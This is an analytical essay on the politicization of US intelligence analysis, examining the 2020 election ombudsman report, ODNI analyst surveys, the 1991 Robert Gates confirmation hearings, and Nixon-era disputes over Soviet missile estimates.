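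That charge concerns what officials told the public, which is Pillar's first type of politicization. Curlee also uses Iraq as her main example of cherry-picking, because disputed claims about aluminum tubes reached the public while the dissents stayed classified. An administration can cherry-pick even if its analysts have written honest reports.

Pillar thinks the argument over al-Qaida also affected the analysis of Iraq's weapons. Intelligence officers had repeatedly resisted the claim that Iraq and al-Qaida were allies, and supporters of the war accused them of pursuing their own policy. Each dispute reduced the agencies' credibility with policymakers. Pillar suggests that by the time the agencies might have raised doubts about the weapons, they were less willing to have another.

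### When analysts have politics of their own

Analysts may also want to frustrate a policymaker they dislike. The CIA economists who played down arms shipments through Sihanoukville during the Vietnam War seem to have done this. Barry Zulauf, ODNI's analytic ombudsman, found signs of a similar problem in the analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 US election. His report, which ODNI sent to the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2021, describes "politicization from above and below" (ODNI, 2021).

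Analysts who worked on China appeared reluctant to have their work brought forward because they tended to disagree with the Trump administration's policies. Zulauf paraphrases them as saying they didn't want their intelligence used to support those policies. He writes that this would violate the standard requiring analysis to be independent of political considerations. Analysts who worked on Russia complained of the opposite problem. They said managers delayed what the analysts considered clear evidence of Russian influence, or didn't want to take it to policymakers, because it was not well received.

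Some of the difference between the two groups had an innocent cause: they defined "influence" and "interference" differently, and the agencies had a written guide to such terms for Russia but none for China. Policymakers noticed that they were getting different amounts of intelligence, with different levels of confidence, about activities that looked much the same to them, and they asked hard questions about it. By Zulauf's account, their complaint and some of the changes that followed had some basis in tradecraft.

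Other changes are harder to defend. In May 2020 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, published a memo that opened with what the agencies didn't know and, according to analysts, buried what they did know about threats to the election. Richard Grenell, then acting director of national intelligence, had held the memo up for weeks, and Zulauf writes that the edits to it appeared politically motivated. Grenell's successor, John Ratcliffe, insisted on adding material about China to an assessment in August, although he knew most analysts disagreed. Ratcliffe told Zulauf he had based his view on the intelligence.

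There was also pressure on the other side. In October two national intelligence officers wrote a memo with an alternative view of China's activities. CIA managers urged officers on loan from the agency to withdraw their support for it. Those officers would eventually return to the CIA, so they had reason to worry about displeasing its managers.

Zulauf also asked ODNI's graders to review election products from January to October 2020 against the tradecraft standards. They found no evidence of politicization or a lack of objectivity. But a politicized report can still earn good grades because, as Zulauf explains, the signs would come from the editing and coordination behind the scenes, which graders who see only a finished product can't judge.

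No ODNI official told Zulauf that an edit was explicitly political. Its leaders said they were looking for a way to deliver intelligence that the administration "would consume." Agencies often have to do that, but the wish to please a reader can change a judgment in the process. By the time the changes reached the analysts, many saw them as political. Zulauf thinks that some analysts, remembering Iraq, then lost their objectivity because they felt they had to fight for their conclusions.

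Each side has stressed the part of the report that suits it. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Ratcliffe complained of "undue pressure" on analysts who held the alternative view about China. In The National Interest's *Depoliticizing Intelligence*, Pillar uses the report to accuse Grenell and Ratcliffe of delaying and distorting analysis. Zulauf's wording supports both complaints. But he did not interview Grenell, he granted some witnesses anonymity, and he did not say how many China analysts had expressed reluctance, so readers can't tell from his report which kind of pressure was more common.

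The agencies' final assessment, ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), did include the dissent. The majority concluded that China had not tried to affect the result, but the national intelligence officer for cyber thought it had taken some steps to undermine Trump's reelection.

AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (2026) describes a January 2021 memo in which Zulauf wrote that analysts did not want "that vulgarian in the Oval Office" to use their work. If the account is accurate, the memo is stronger evidence of political motives than the paraphrase in Zulauf's report to the Senate. But it would only be evidence of what some analysts wanted, and would not show that the majority's judgment about China was wrong.

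### How often do analysts say it happens?

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has surveyed analysts and their managers about objectivity every year since 2006. In 2015 it asked whether anyone had tried to distort or suppress their analysis "in the face of persuasive evidence." *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts felt superiors distorted findings* (Ali, 2016) reports that 40 percent of respondents at US Central Command, which directs American military operations in the Middle East, said yes, compared with an average of 13 percent. Only 36 percent were confident that their managers weren't deliberately distorting or suppressing their work, compared with an average of 72 percent at the other eight military commands.

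About 4,000 people across the agencies answered the survey, including 125 at Central Command. In a random sample of that size, a difference between 40 and 13 percent would be unlikely to arise by chance. But replies were voluntary, and ODNI warned readers to be careful about drawing broad conclusions about each command. The Intercept reports that 65 percent of respondents believed their work had been suppressed or distorted, which doesn't match the 40 percent in Ali's report. Ali connects the 65 percent with a follow-up answer about politicization.

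Other evidence suggested a problem at Central Command. Tomes cites a Daily Beast report that some 50 analysts had formally complained about changes to their assessments of the Islamic State and al-Qaida's Syrian branch. A joint task force of the House of Representatives found that leadership had deteriorated after a change of commanders in 2013 and that dozens of analysts considered the atmosphere toxic. According to a passage of its report quoted by HSToday, more than half of the analysts said that the command's procedures and organization hampered objective analysis. The task force also concluded that the command had described the fight against the Islamic State too favorably.

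The Pentagon's inspector general was more cautious. His report, released in early 2017, did not substantiate the most serious charge, that senior intelligence officers had falsified intelligence, but it confirmed that many analysts believed their leaders were distorting it. The Pentagon released only 190 of the report's 542 pages, and one critic quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report* called it a "whitewash."

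Officials at other agencies told Ali that the White House had not caused the problem. If they were right, Central Command's managers may have distorted analysis without instruction from policymakers, perhaps because they wanted to report success. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper said the command's 2016 results were similar to those elsewhere and gave new commanders some of the credit. That improvement is further evidence that the managers influenced the analysis.

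Central Command was unusual in 2015, but complaints also came from elsewhere. In the 2022 survey published by ODNI, 18 percent of respondents across the agencies said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year. About a third of those people, or 6 to 7 percent of all respondents, said it happened at least monthly. The question differed from the one asked in 2015, so the 18 percent can't show whether the problem had grown.

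A wish to please the reader accounts for only some of these complaints. The 2022 survey also asked about the President's Daily Brief, and 36 percent of those with an opinion rated their experience of its objectivity as mixed or unsatisfactory. Of that group, 24 percent mainly blamed pressure to reach consensus, and 15 percent mainly blamed distortion or suppression due to "considerations regarding the consumer." That 15 percent is about 5 percent of everyone who gave a rating. The figure may be too low, because an analyst might not know that a manager who insisted on consensus was thinking of the president.

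Surveys at Central Command were too small to establish much. In two later rounds published by ODNI, 4 of 55 respondents (7 percent) and then 9 of 39 (23 percent) reported distortion or suppression, an increase of five people. When nine respondents described the most serious incident, six complained of changes to things like judgments, sourcing or expressions of uncertainty, and one said that someone had dictated the conclusion. Four blamed an intelligence professional from another agency or command. Nine answers prove very little, but they fit Pillar's view that most distortion is subtler than an order.

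The most recent evidence comes from a survey by the CIA's ombudsman. Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic in 2026 that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen "significantly" since Trump returned to office. Harris relied on people familiar with the results, which the CIA has not published, and it is unclear how many employees responded, according to the passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*. Al Jazeera's Arabic-language summary adds that many respondents criticized Tulsi Gabbard, the former director of national intelligence, but most were satisfied with their own managers. The CIA replied that it was committed to giving policymakers independent analysis.

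A rise in concern could mean that analysts face more political pressure in their own jobs, or that they have seen what happened to colleagues elsewhere. Their satisfaction with their own managers suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Concern can still change what analysts write, since a person who fears punishment may drop a subject before any manager asks her to. But the results may reflect the views of the most worried employees more than those of others.

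Self-reports can both miss politicization and exaggerate it. An analyst who has unconsciously softened a judgment will answer "no," and one who is afraid to complain may do the same. Another may answer "yes" because a manager corrected a weak argument. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, so the true rate of politicization could be higher or lower than 18 percent. The surveys are more useful for finding units whose answers differ sharply from the rest, as Central Command's did, so that investigators can examine their drafts.

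## What did the 1991 Gates hearings show?

Outsiders rarely see the drafts and memos that could show who changed an intelligence judgment and why. In 1991 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a collection of them as it considered Robert Gates's nomination as director of central intelligence, the official who then ran the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies. Former CIA analysts testified that Gates had slanted analysis in the 1980s to suit the Reagan administration and his boss, William Casey. Other officers said he had simply demanded better work.

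### Gates and Casey's CIA

Gates joined the CIA as an analyst in 1966 and later spent several years on the National Security Council staff, so he had both written intelligence and worked for the people who read it. He became head of CIA analysis in January 1982 under Casey, President Reagan's director of central intelligence, and Casey's deputy in April 1986. Reagan chose him to succeed Casey in 1987, but Gates withdrew because of questions about his role in the Iran-Contra affair, as Time recounts. In that affair, officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates again in June 1991.

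Three days after taking over CIA analysis, Gates gave his new staff a harsh speech, which appears in the hearing transcripts (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Nomination of Robert M. Gates*, 1992). He said that while working at the White House he had seen analysis that was irrelevant, late or unfocused, and analysts who claimed to be experts on countries whose languages they couldn't read. He added that their most important readers believed these problems existed, whether or not the analysts agreed.

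Gates announced 11 changes. Division chiefs would have to spend at least a year in a policy agency or another office that used CIA analysis. Managers would judge research programs by their relevance to the president and the National Security Council. Each analyst's work would go into a file that would largely determine promotions, and Gates would review every draft assessment before publication. He also invited analysts with minority views to write to him and promised that nobody would suffer for doing so. Given that option, he said, analysts had no excuse for taking complaints outside the agency.

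Several of these changes resemble what outside panels recommended in the 1990s to make analysis more useful. But they also gave one reader, Gates, great power over analysts, who needed his approval to publish and a good file to win promotion. Their position was much like that of the employees in Prendergast's model of yes-men, who try to guess what the boss thinks.

Policymakers' dissatisfaction also helped determine where Gates pushed hardest. He testified that surveys of intelligence users had suggested the CIA's weakest subject was Soviet policy in the Third World. Nearly all the later accusations came from the part of the Soviet office that covered it. Gates thought its analysts resented a demanding manager, especially after a reorganization that had given many analysts new bosses and moved their office to a distant building. That is plausible, but the same analysts would also have complained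 if he had been bending analysis toward the views of dissatisfied policymakers.

### What the witnesses said

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence met in closed session on 25 September to hear the charges of slanting, then decided that the public should hear them too. Its report, *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991), says that about 80 analysts gave interviews about them. The senators wanted to know whether Gates had ordered changes that the evidence didn't support, held back analysis to reduce its effect on policy, or intimidated analysts into silence.

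Melvin Goodman, a former division chief in the Soviet office, accused Gates of imposing conclusions without evidence. Jennifer Glaudemans, a former analyst in the same office, also testified about the slanting of intelligence. Harold Ford, who had spent more than 30 years at the CIA and had been acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, opposed the nomination although he got along well with Gates. The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence* attributes his opposition to principle and professionalism. Gates replied that Ford seemed to have no complaint about their work together and had let others' criticism persuade him.

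Gates relied on testimony from three other officers. Graham Fuller had been the national intelligence officer responsible for the Iran estimate. Douglas MacEachin had run the Soviet office, and Lawrence Gershwin was the national intelligence officer for strategic programs. According to The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction*, MacEachin pointed out that the CIA had found Soviet military spending to be leveling off, contrary to the defense secretary's warnings. Gershwin said that an estimate that Soviet missiles were less accurate than previously thought had "caused a lot of grief."

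These examples show that the administration didn't always get the analysis it wanted. But they concern missiles and military budgets, and most of the accusations were about Soviet activity in the Third World. Gates could have tolerated unwelcome analysis on one subject and discouraged it on another.

### The shooting of the Pope

In May 1981 a Turkish gunman, Mehmet Ali Agca, shot and wounded Pope John Paul II. Some people suspected that the Soviet Union had arranged the attack through Bulgaria. In April 1985 the CIA produced an assessment titled *Agca's Attempt to Kill the Pope: The Case for Soviet Involvement*. Goodman testified that Gates had rewritten its key judgments and summary, and had removed a scope note telling readers that the assessment examined only the case for Soviet involvement. He also said there was very good evidence from sensitive sources against Soviet involvement.

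Two people who had worked on the paper contradicted him in sworn statements, which Gates summarized for the committee. Lance Haus, the project manager, said he had written the cover letter and had removed the scope note himself because it was no longer relevant. He and Kay Oliver, one of the drafters, said that these changes and the key judgments had come from lower levels, without direction from Gates. Several participants also remembered Gates asking for a section on the weaknesses in the case against Moscow.

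Haus and Oliver's evidence about who edited the paper is stronger than Goodman's. Gates said that Goodman had not been directly involved, while Haus and Oliver had. Haus had a reason to defend his own paper, but he was also accepting responsibility for removing the note.

Gates's own memory was limited. When Senator John Glenn asked whether he had dropped the scope note, he answered, "Not according to these analysts, Senator." He said he had reviewed about 2,500 papers and estimates and had done "a major data dump" when he left the CIA. He had reconstructed much of his defense over the previous few days from documents and other people's accounts.

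Haus's statement also doesn't explain why the paper leaned toward Soviet guilt. Gates had been uneasy enough in 1985 to commission a review, known as the Cowey report. Glenn read out its finding that many interviewees thought the title and one-sided evidence had slanted the paper. Gates said the reviewers had found no instructions from the CIA's leaders. But they had also found that lower-level staff were swayed by their guesses about what those leaders hoped to hear.

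Gates testified that Casey believed the Soviets had been behind the attack, or had at least known about it, and that Casey's views were generally known throughout the agency. John McMahon, Casey's deputy at the time, was just as sure that the Soviets weren't involved, because the attack was so amateurish. In Tetlock's experiments, people shifted their positions toward a listener whose views they knew. CIA analysts had two such listeners who disagreed, which should have weakened the effect. But Casey outranked McMahon, and the paper's title fit Casey's view.

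After the paper came out, Gates asked MacEachin's office to argue the opposite case. A list of documents printed by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence includes a memo dated 20 May 1985 with the same title as the first paper, except for the words "the Case Against Soviet Involvement." This counts in Gates's favor, but some policymakers may have seen only the case for Soviet involvement. According to the list, the briefers who carried the President's Daily Brief were to deliver numbered copies of the first paper, and Gates sent Vice President Bush a memo on the subject. The second paper was a "memorandum for the record," which officials normally write for their files.

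### The estimate on Iran

In May 1985 the agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, which agencies produce more quickly than a regular estimate. It described the Soviet Union as well positioned to increase its influence there. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the estimate went to Reagan and encouraged him to sell weapons to Iran. George Shultz, then secretary of state, later accused Casey of "cooking" the intelligence to support his own policy. Gates conceded that parts of the estimate had proved inaccurate but called them honest mistakes.

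Gates's critics said that the CIA's Soviet analysts had documented Moscow's failure to gain influence in Tehran, and that the estimate reversed this conclusion without new evidence. Fuller had rewritten the section on the Soviet Union. He recalled showing Gates the Soviet office's version and his own, and said Gates preferred his. According to the critics, Fuller then told a meeting of the agencies that Gates had approved the draft and that nobody could change it. Fuller admitted citing Gates's agreement but denied cutting off debate. Gates said Fuller had used his name without his knowledge.

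Gates's best evidence was a memo by Charles Herseth, who represented the CIA in the drafting. The relevant CIA offices, including the Soviet office, had reviewed the draft on 13 May, the day before the agencies met. Herseth wrote that the changes he planned to propose were mainly factual and wouldn't significantly alter the estimate. The only real problem he mentioned concerned Iranian exiles. Gates added that the Soviet analysts never took their complaint to their office director, to Richard Kerr, who was then his deputy, or to him. He also maintained that there had been new evidence, citing reports that month of Iranian interest in better relations with Moscow.

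The memo makes it unlikely that anyone objected strongly on 13 May. The critics said Fuller made his remark at the next day's meeting, so it can't explain any silence before then. It could explain why nobody appealed afterward, since an analyst who believed Gates had already chosen Fuller's version would have had little reason to ask him to reconsider. The files would look the same if that analyst had agreed with the decision.

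Gates did get one dissent removed from the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau wanted a footnote about Iran's internal stability, and Casey ruled that the estimate should reflect all views. Gates thought the difference was too small to mention, so after the meeting he called Morton Abramowitz, the bureau's head, and persuaded him to drop the footnote. It had nothing to do with Soviet influence, and Abramowitz could have refused. But without it, policymakers had one less sign that the agencies disagreed about Iran.

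Glaudemans later argued in the Los Angeles Times (*Has Gates learned his lesson?*) that more accurate intelligence might have led someone to question the "false sense of urgency" about Iran. She may be right, but Reagan's aides had other reasons for selling arms, including the hope of freeing American hostages, so a better estimate might not have stopped the sales.

Critics also accused Gates of pressing analysts in 1985 and 1986 to report that Iran was supporting less terrorism, which would have made the arms sales easier to defend. The documents he cited contain evidence for and against this. In November 1985 the CIA's Near East office reported, in a publication that Gates said he hadn't reviewed, that Iranian-sponsored terrorism had "dropped off substantially" that year. Later reports said such terrorism was below its peak but still high. A policymaker who wanted to sell arms could have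 quoted the first report and ignored the others.

### Soviet support for terrorism

In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig publicly accused the Soviet Union of directing international terrorism, and the CIA drafted an estimate on the question. Gates, then Casey's chief of staff, said he had told Casey and his deputy, Admiral Bobby Inman, that the draft effectively disproved Haig's claim. But he thought it left out indirect Soviet help, such as money, weapons, training and safe haven. Casey and Inman ordered a new draft.

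Gates's critics said Casey had told him to rewrite the key judgments and change the text to show extensive Soviet involvement. They also said the new draft implied Soviet support for European terrorist groups despite evidence to the contrary. Gates replied that he hadn't supervised any analysts at the time. He also quoted the House intelligence committee, whose staff had examined the drafting. They called the process "indisputably difficult" but judged the result very high in quality and praised it for separating strong evidence from weak.

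An analyst can believe that Moscow helps a terrorist group indirectly but doesn't direct it. Adding indirect help made the estimate more complete, but it also gave an administration that wanted to blame Moscow something it could use. An honest estimate would address help and control separately so that readers couldn't confuse them, and Ford's testimony suggests that the final version did. The Nation reports that he told the senators the estimate had found no proof that Moscow was masterminding terrorism, which greatly displeased Casey. Because Ford opposed Gates, his testimony is good evidence that the redrafting didn't give Casey everything he wanted.

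The same issue came up in 1985, when Gates approved an outside analyst's study of whether Iran, Libya and Syria were working together against the United States with Soviet encouragement. His critics said he wanted a paper asserting that Moscow coordinated the three countries' terrorism, and that he endorsed an estimate saying so over the objections of senior analysts of the Soviet Union. Gates answered that an experienced CIA analyst, not the contractor, had drafted the estimate. He said it described Moscow as benefiting from the three countries' hostility to the United States but facing drawbacks if it got too close to them. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the estimate.

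### Gates answers 20 allegations

Gates returned on 3 October and answered 20 allegations one by one. Some answers were strong because he could cite published judgments that the administration would have disliked. For example, he was accused of exaggerating the successes of the Contras, whom Reagan supported. Gates cited National Intelligence Estimates from February 1985 and March 1986 that described serious problems among the Contras and forecast that they would become less effective.

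In another strong document, a memo from October 1986, Gates complained that the CIA might be missing important changes in the Soviet Union under its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He wrote that "everything seems too pat" and that Soviet society was more turbulent than the agency was reporting. He would have had no reason to write this if he had only wanted analysts to portray an unchanging enemy.

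Gates's answer to the charge of suppression was weaker. Critics said he had blocked a memo showing that Soviet activity in the Third World was stagnant or declining. Gates conceded that he might have found a particular paper inadequate, but submitted a list of ten published papers on related subjects, with titles such as "A Global Survey of Soviet Political Presence." The list shows that analysts could publish on the subject, but it leaves out rejected drafts, so it can't show whether Gates returned papers that reported a decline more often than papers that reported growth.

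Gates's reply about Nicaragua shows that a rejection can be hard to judge even with the document in hand. He had stopped a paper concluding that Moscow would not send MiG fighter jets to Nicaragua's left-wing government. In his note to the head of the Soviet office, he wrote that this conclusion "may well be true" and that he leaned toward it himself. But he found the analysis loose, thought it added nothing new, and complained that it left out a point about Moscow's continuing commitment to the Third World.

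Either a manager who cared only about quality or one who wanted more emphasis on the Soviet threat could have written that note. To tell which kind Gates was, the committee would have needed his notes on equally loose papers that made the Soviet Union look more threatening.

Gates also argued that a systematic effort to corrupt analysis would have required hundreds of people, including Inman, McMahon, Kerr and the heads of other agencies, to take part in it or ignore it. This is a good argument against the broadest version of the charge, but it is less convincing against a narrower one, because Gates said the complaints came mostly from one part of one office. A few managers could have distorted the work there without the knowledge of people who studied Japan's economy or Soviet submarines.

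### Pressure without an order

Gates told the committee that he used to ask analysts whether anyone had distorted their work. They almost always said no, but they had heard that it happened in the next branch over. When he went there, he got the same answer. The CIA's inspectors general similarly found that many people in the Soviet office, especially junior analysts, believed politicization occurred, but they couldn't identify any concrete examples.

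The story suggests that some of the fear came from rumor. But the analysts who said no to Gates were answering the man who reviewed their drafts, so the inspectors' results are better evidence. The inspectors would also have missed analysts who avoided a conclusion because of what they had heard about the next branch.

After the hearings, an analyst named Limberg described an incident that could have started such rumors. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), he and his colleagues gave Gates an inch-thick report indicating that Soviet investment in the Third World was slowing, contrary to Casey's intuition. Limberg said that Gates glanced at the key judgments, threw the paper aside and warned them that "he never wanted to see this happen again." Gates told the committee that he didn't recall the meetings and doubted that the account was balanced and accurate.

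If Limberg's account is right, the analysts who wrote the report had good reason to avoid similar conclusions later, even though Gates had not asked them to change a word. But the account was one man's memory of events several years earlier. The committee could have compared it with the recollections of the other analysts in the room.

Gates could also exert influence through other managers. Critics accused him of removing a senior officer from the Soviet office. MacEachin said the decision was his own, made because the officer's division seemed to see itself as fighting "a holy war with the Administration." The officer kept his rank and continued to review the office's papers on foreign policy. But Gates acknowledged that he had expressed dissatisfaction with the division's work. Even if MacEachin agreed with him entirely, an analyst watching from outside could have concluded that displeasing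 Gates was bad for one's career.

Senator Glenn also worried about the effect of a leader's public opinions. Gates had given a speech in 1987 that Glenn saw as support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Glenn said subordinates who knew their boss's view would change the wording of the reports they sent him. Gates said he could make a case that the speech wasn't advocacy, but he agreed not to give one like it as director.

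Some of the pressure came from policymakers. US law allowed aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that the country didn't possess a nuclear explosive device. Glenn asked whether officials had pushed the CIA to shade its analysis. Gates said they had asked it to be very careful about its wording, but never to change a conclusion. According to Gates, policymakers looked for uncertainties that would allow another year of aid, while lawyers picked apart the analysis. In such a case, adding one "possibly" to a true sentence may be enough to let policymakers continue the aid.

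After the session on 2 October, Senator Frank Murkowski recalled that Gershwin and MacEachin had advised the committee to weigh the conflicting testimony by relying on evidence and firsthand knowledge and disregarding hearsay. This is sensible advice for deciding who edited the Pope paper, and it favored Gates, because the people who had handled the disputed documents mostly supported him. It works less well for deciding whether analysts were afraid, because what they heard from one another, although hearsay about Gates, is direct evidence of what they believed would happen if they displeased him.

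### Why readers' approval couldn't settle it

Gates told the committee that many observers and "customers" had said that the quality and relevance of CIA analysis improved during those years. He also said that congressional committees had received most of the same assessments and hundreds of briefings a year, with very few complaints. This was a weak defense against the accusation that Gates had given policymakers what they wanted, because policymakers would have been pleased in that case too. It would have been a good defense if the analysts had been accused of writing badly.

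Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the analysis became more accurate and a 50 percent chance that it only became more agreeable. If either change would lead readers to report an improvement 80 percent of the time, their praise leaves the odds where they were:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 50 percent.

The senator would learn more from complaints by the administration. Suppose honest analysis has a 60 percent chance of causing an angry dispute with the White House in a given year, and slanted analysis has a 20 percent chance. Learning of such a dispute would raise the chance that the analysis was honest from 50 to 75 percent. Gershwin's story about the missile estimate was therefore better evidence for Gates than any number of satisfied readers, although it concerned only missiles.

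Not all policymakers wanted the same thing. Shultz, a senior policymaker, complained that Casey had cooked the intelligence. If Shultz was right, Casey had his own policy goals while running the intelligence agencies. An average satisfaction score from the Reagan administration would have combined the opinions of officials who liked an estimate because it supported their policies with those of officials who distrusted it for that reason.

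### The votes

On 18 October the committee voted 11 to 4 to recommend Gates. By its own account, it had reviewed thousands of documents, and Gates had answered almost 900 questions. Elaine Sciolino of The New York Times reported that Gates had convinced most of the members that he had not tailored intelligence. Her article, *CIA Panel Rejects View That Reports Were Slanted* (1992), appears in the Senate's official record with comments by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan.

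Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the four who voted no, wrote that Limberg's account strongly reinforced what other analysts had said about a "cancer of politicization" at the CIA. He and the majority had much of the same evidence, but they could reasonably disagree because senators could reject a nominee without proof beyond a reasonable doubt but didn't have to reject one over unproven charges.

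The full Senate debated the nomination on 5 November and confirmed Gates by 64 votes to 31. One supporter, quoted in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates* (1991), argued that Gates had shown his independence by saying publicly in 1983 that the Soviet economy was weak. That is some evidence of an open mind, but a person could believe the Soviet economy was weak and still exaggerate Soviet influence abroad. David Boren, the committee's chairman, said in the same record that the process would make Gates a better director because he would be more sensitive to the agency's problems. He promised that the committee would keep monitoring the objectivity of analysis, whoever became director.

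### The CIA questions its analysts

Gates had told the committee that he would take eight steps if the Senate confirmed him or Congress agreed. These included judging managers partly by their openness to other views, adding lessons on integrity to training courses, and having the inspector general pay special attention to the analytical process. He also suggested a council of retired officers who could hear complaints as ombudsmen. After taking office, he telephoned analysts still at the CIA who had signed sworn statements against him, and told them he wouldn't punish them.

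He also set up a task force on politicization under Edward Proctor, who had headed CIA analysis in the 1970s. Its members interviewed more than 100 analysts and managers. They also sent anonymous questionnaires to people chosen at random, and another 250 people, more than 75 percent of the recipients, filled them in.

This was a much better survey than most that agencies have sent to policymakers. If 250 people were at least 75 percent of the sample, the task force asked no more than 333, and at most 83 didn't answer. Even if those 83 had all given the same answer, they could have moved any result by no more than 25 percentage points. In the 2023 survey of national security officials, so many people didn't reply that the result for the full sample could have fallen anywhere in a 71-point range. Anonymity also made it safer to criticize Gates, who had commissioned the survey.

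The task force rejected the charge that the CIA had systematically slanted intelligence. An official who paraphrased its classified report told Sciolino that distortion "was not perceived as pervasive" and had much to do with poor management and misunderstandings about editing. A few instances of "modest concern" called for action. Yet the questionnaires were full of sharp complaints, especially from less experienced analysts, that managers had unfairly edited, delayed or rejected reports that didn't say what the managers thought they should.

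The task force could report both results because it defined politicization narrowly, as changing, delaying or suppressing an assessment to avoid offending a policymaker. A manager who rejected a report because it contradicted his own opinion would not count. The critics at the hearings had used a broader definition, which included distortion by a manager's personal views and an atmosphere in which analysts censored themselves. The analysts' complaints and the Cowey report had described these kinds of distortion.

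Whether distortion was pervasive also depends on how one counts. If managers had distorted 2 percent of the roughly 2,500 major assessments and estimates produced under Gates, most analysts would never have seen it happen, but 50 documents would have been wrong, and the damage would have depended on which ones. A low overall rate therefore doesn't show that the disputed papers were sound. The rate still matters, because an agency needs to know how common a problem is in order to fix it. One intelligence official went too far in telling Sciolino that what mattered was that politicization happened at all, and that it was irrelevant whether it was widespread.

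Proctor's group recommended better training, fewer layers of review, dissenting views in published papers, and written procedures for handling accusations. Sciolino noted that these ideas didn't seem to go beyond what Gates had already proposed. Ford agreed that tailoring had never been pervasive, but said that where it existed it was "more than just a matter of misperceptions and poor management skills."

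Moynihan said he had accused the CIA of missing the collapse of the Soviet Union, never of slanting its work. As late as 1987, he said, the agency had reported that income per person was higher in East Germany than in West Germany. He thought the task force let the agency avoid addressing this failure by answering a charge of bad faith instead. He also complained that the press had seen the secret report before senators had. Boren said in the Senate and House intelligence committees' *S. 2198 and S. 421 to Reorganize the United States Intelligence Community* (1993) that the committees had received the reports of Gates's task forces by 1 April.

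At the hearings, Gates had argued that the CIA's problem with politicization was mostly one of perception. In *Guarding Against Politicization*, a speech he gave in the agency's auditorium on 16 March 1992, he said that even the perception of a tainted search for truth "deeply troubles us," and should (Gates, 1992). *When Politics and Intelligence Meet* attributes to him, as director, a passage reporting that almost everyone agreed politicization meant deliberately distorting analysis to favor a preferred line, whatever the evidence. According to the passage, most people saw the "classic" form as forcing analysis to conform to policymakers' views. Neither description fits the Cowey report's account of the Pope paper, in which the staff had leaned toward what they thought their leaders wanted without anyone forcing them.

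## What happens when policymakers are openly dissatisfied?

Readers' praise couldn't show whether Gates had improved the CIA's analysis or only made it more agreeable. Complaints can be more informative, because an angry official will often say what is wrong with a report. But officials complain about careless work and also about sound work that gets in their way. A dissatisfied president can also order reforms, replace the head of an agency or dismiss the analysts.

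### Nixon, Kissinger and a Soviet missile

Richard Nixon took office in 1969 with a grudge against the intelligence agencies. According to Marchio, in *Review of National Intelligence*, he blamed his narrow defeat in the 1960 election partly on how they had handled claims that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had a low opinion of the agencies' work. Andrew Marshall, a member of Kissinger's staff, told a CIA officer in 1972 that Kissinger had once said newspaper analysis was better than anything he read in intelligence publications.

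Their most serious early dispute concerned the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. Analysts disagreed about whether it could carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The administration wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, and the threat of such warheads would have helped justify the cost. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) recounts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the SS-9 had these warheads or soon would. The Office of National Estimates, which drafted National Intelligence Estimates for CIA director Richard Helms, concluded that the missile was not intended to carry them.

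The office kept to this conclusion in its 1969 estimate but made concessions on other points. It raised its forecast of the number of Soviet missiles and, for the first time, declined to judge how large the force might become. Helms made the analysts add compromise statements to avoid an open clash, and several agencies dissented in footnotes. The concessions made the estimate vaguer but did not satisfy the White House, where Laurence Lynn, an aide to Kissinger, thought the text looked like "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions."

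In November 1969 Helms sent a questionnaire to Kissinger, Laird and Secretary of State William Rogers, asking how estimates of Soviet forces could be "most useful" to them. Rogers was generally positive but wanted more about Soviet strategy and disagreements among the agencies. Laird was more critical and wanted each estimate compared with earlier ones, so that policymakers could see when the agencies had guessed too high or too low. The office could have met these requests without changing its judgment of the SS-9.

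### Complaints about quality and complaints about conclusions

One way to tell whether a policymaker's complaint is about a report's quality or its conclusion is to ask whether a better-argued report with the same conclusion would satisfy them. Laird seems to have had both kinds of complaint, since he asked for better evidence of the agencies' track record while telling Congress that they were wrong about the SS-9.

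Policymakers can still be right when they complain about a conclusion, as Nixon was about arms shipments through Sihanoukville. They also have reason to resent analysts who treat every challenge as interference. In *Estimating the estimators*, Griffin quotes Paul Wolfowitz, a defense official under several presidents, who complained in 1995 that analysts' claim to special authority was often "a dodge" for hiding ignorance or their own policy bias. Griffin adds that Wolfowitz's handling of the intelligence on Iraq showed the opposite danger.

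Nixon asked James Schlesinger, a senior budget official, to study the intelligence agencies. His report, OMB's *A Review of the Intelligence Community* (1971), was mostly about quality. It found that the cost of intelligence had almost doubled in ten years without a matching improvement in analysis. The agencies had learned a great deal about foreign weapons from satellite photographs, but much less about foreign governments' intentions from other kinds of collection. Analysts were swamped with data, and their hypotheses tended "to harden into dogma." The report also blamed policymakers, who often failed to say what they needed and asked for too much because intelligence cost them nothing.

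Schlesinger's report listed "unpleasant possibilities" that the agencies had tended to overlook, including the shipments through Sihanoukville, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and multiple warheads on the SS-9. By 1971 events had confirmed the first two. The warheads were still in dispute, and the estimates had covered the possibility and included dissents. Listing the warheads with the other two made a disagreement with the White House look like a proven failure.

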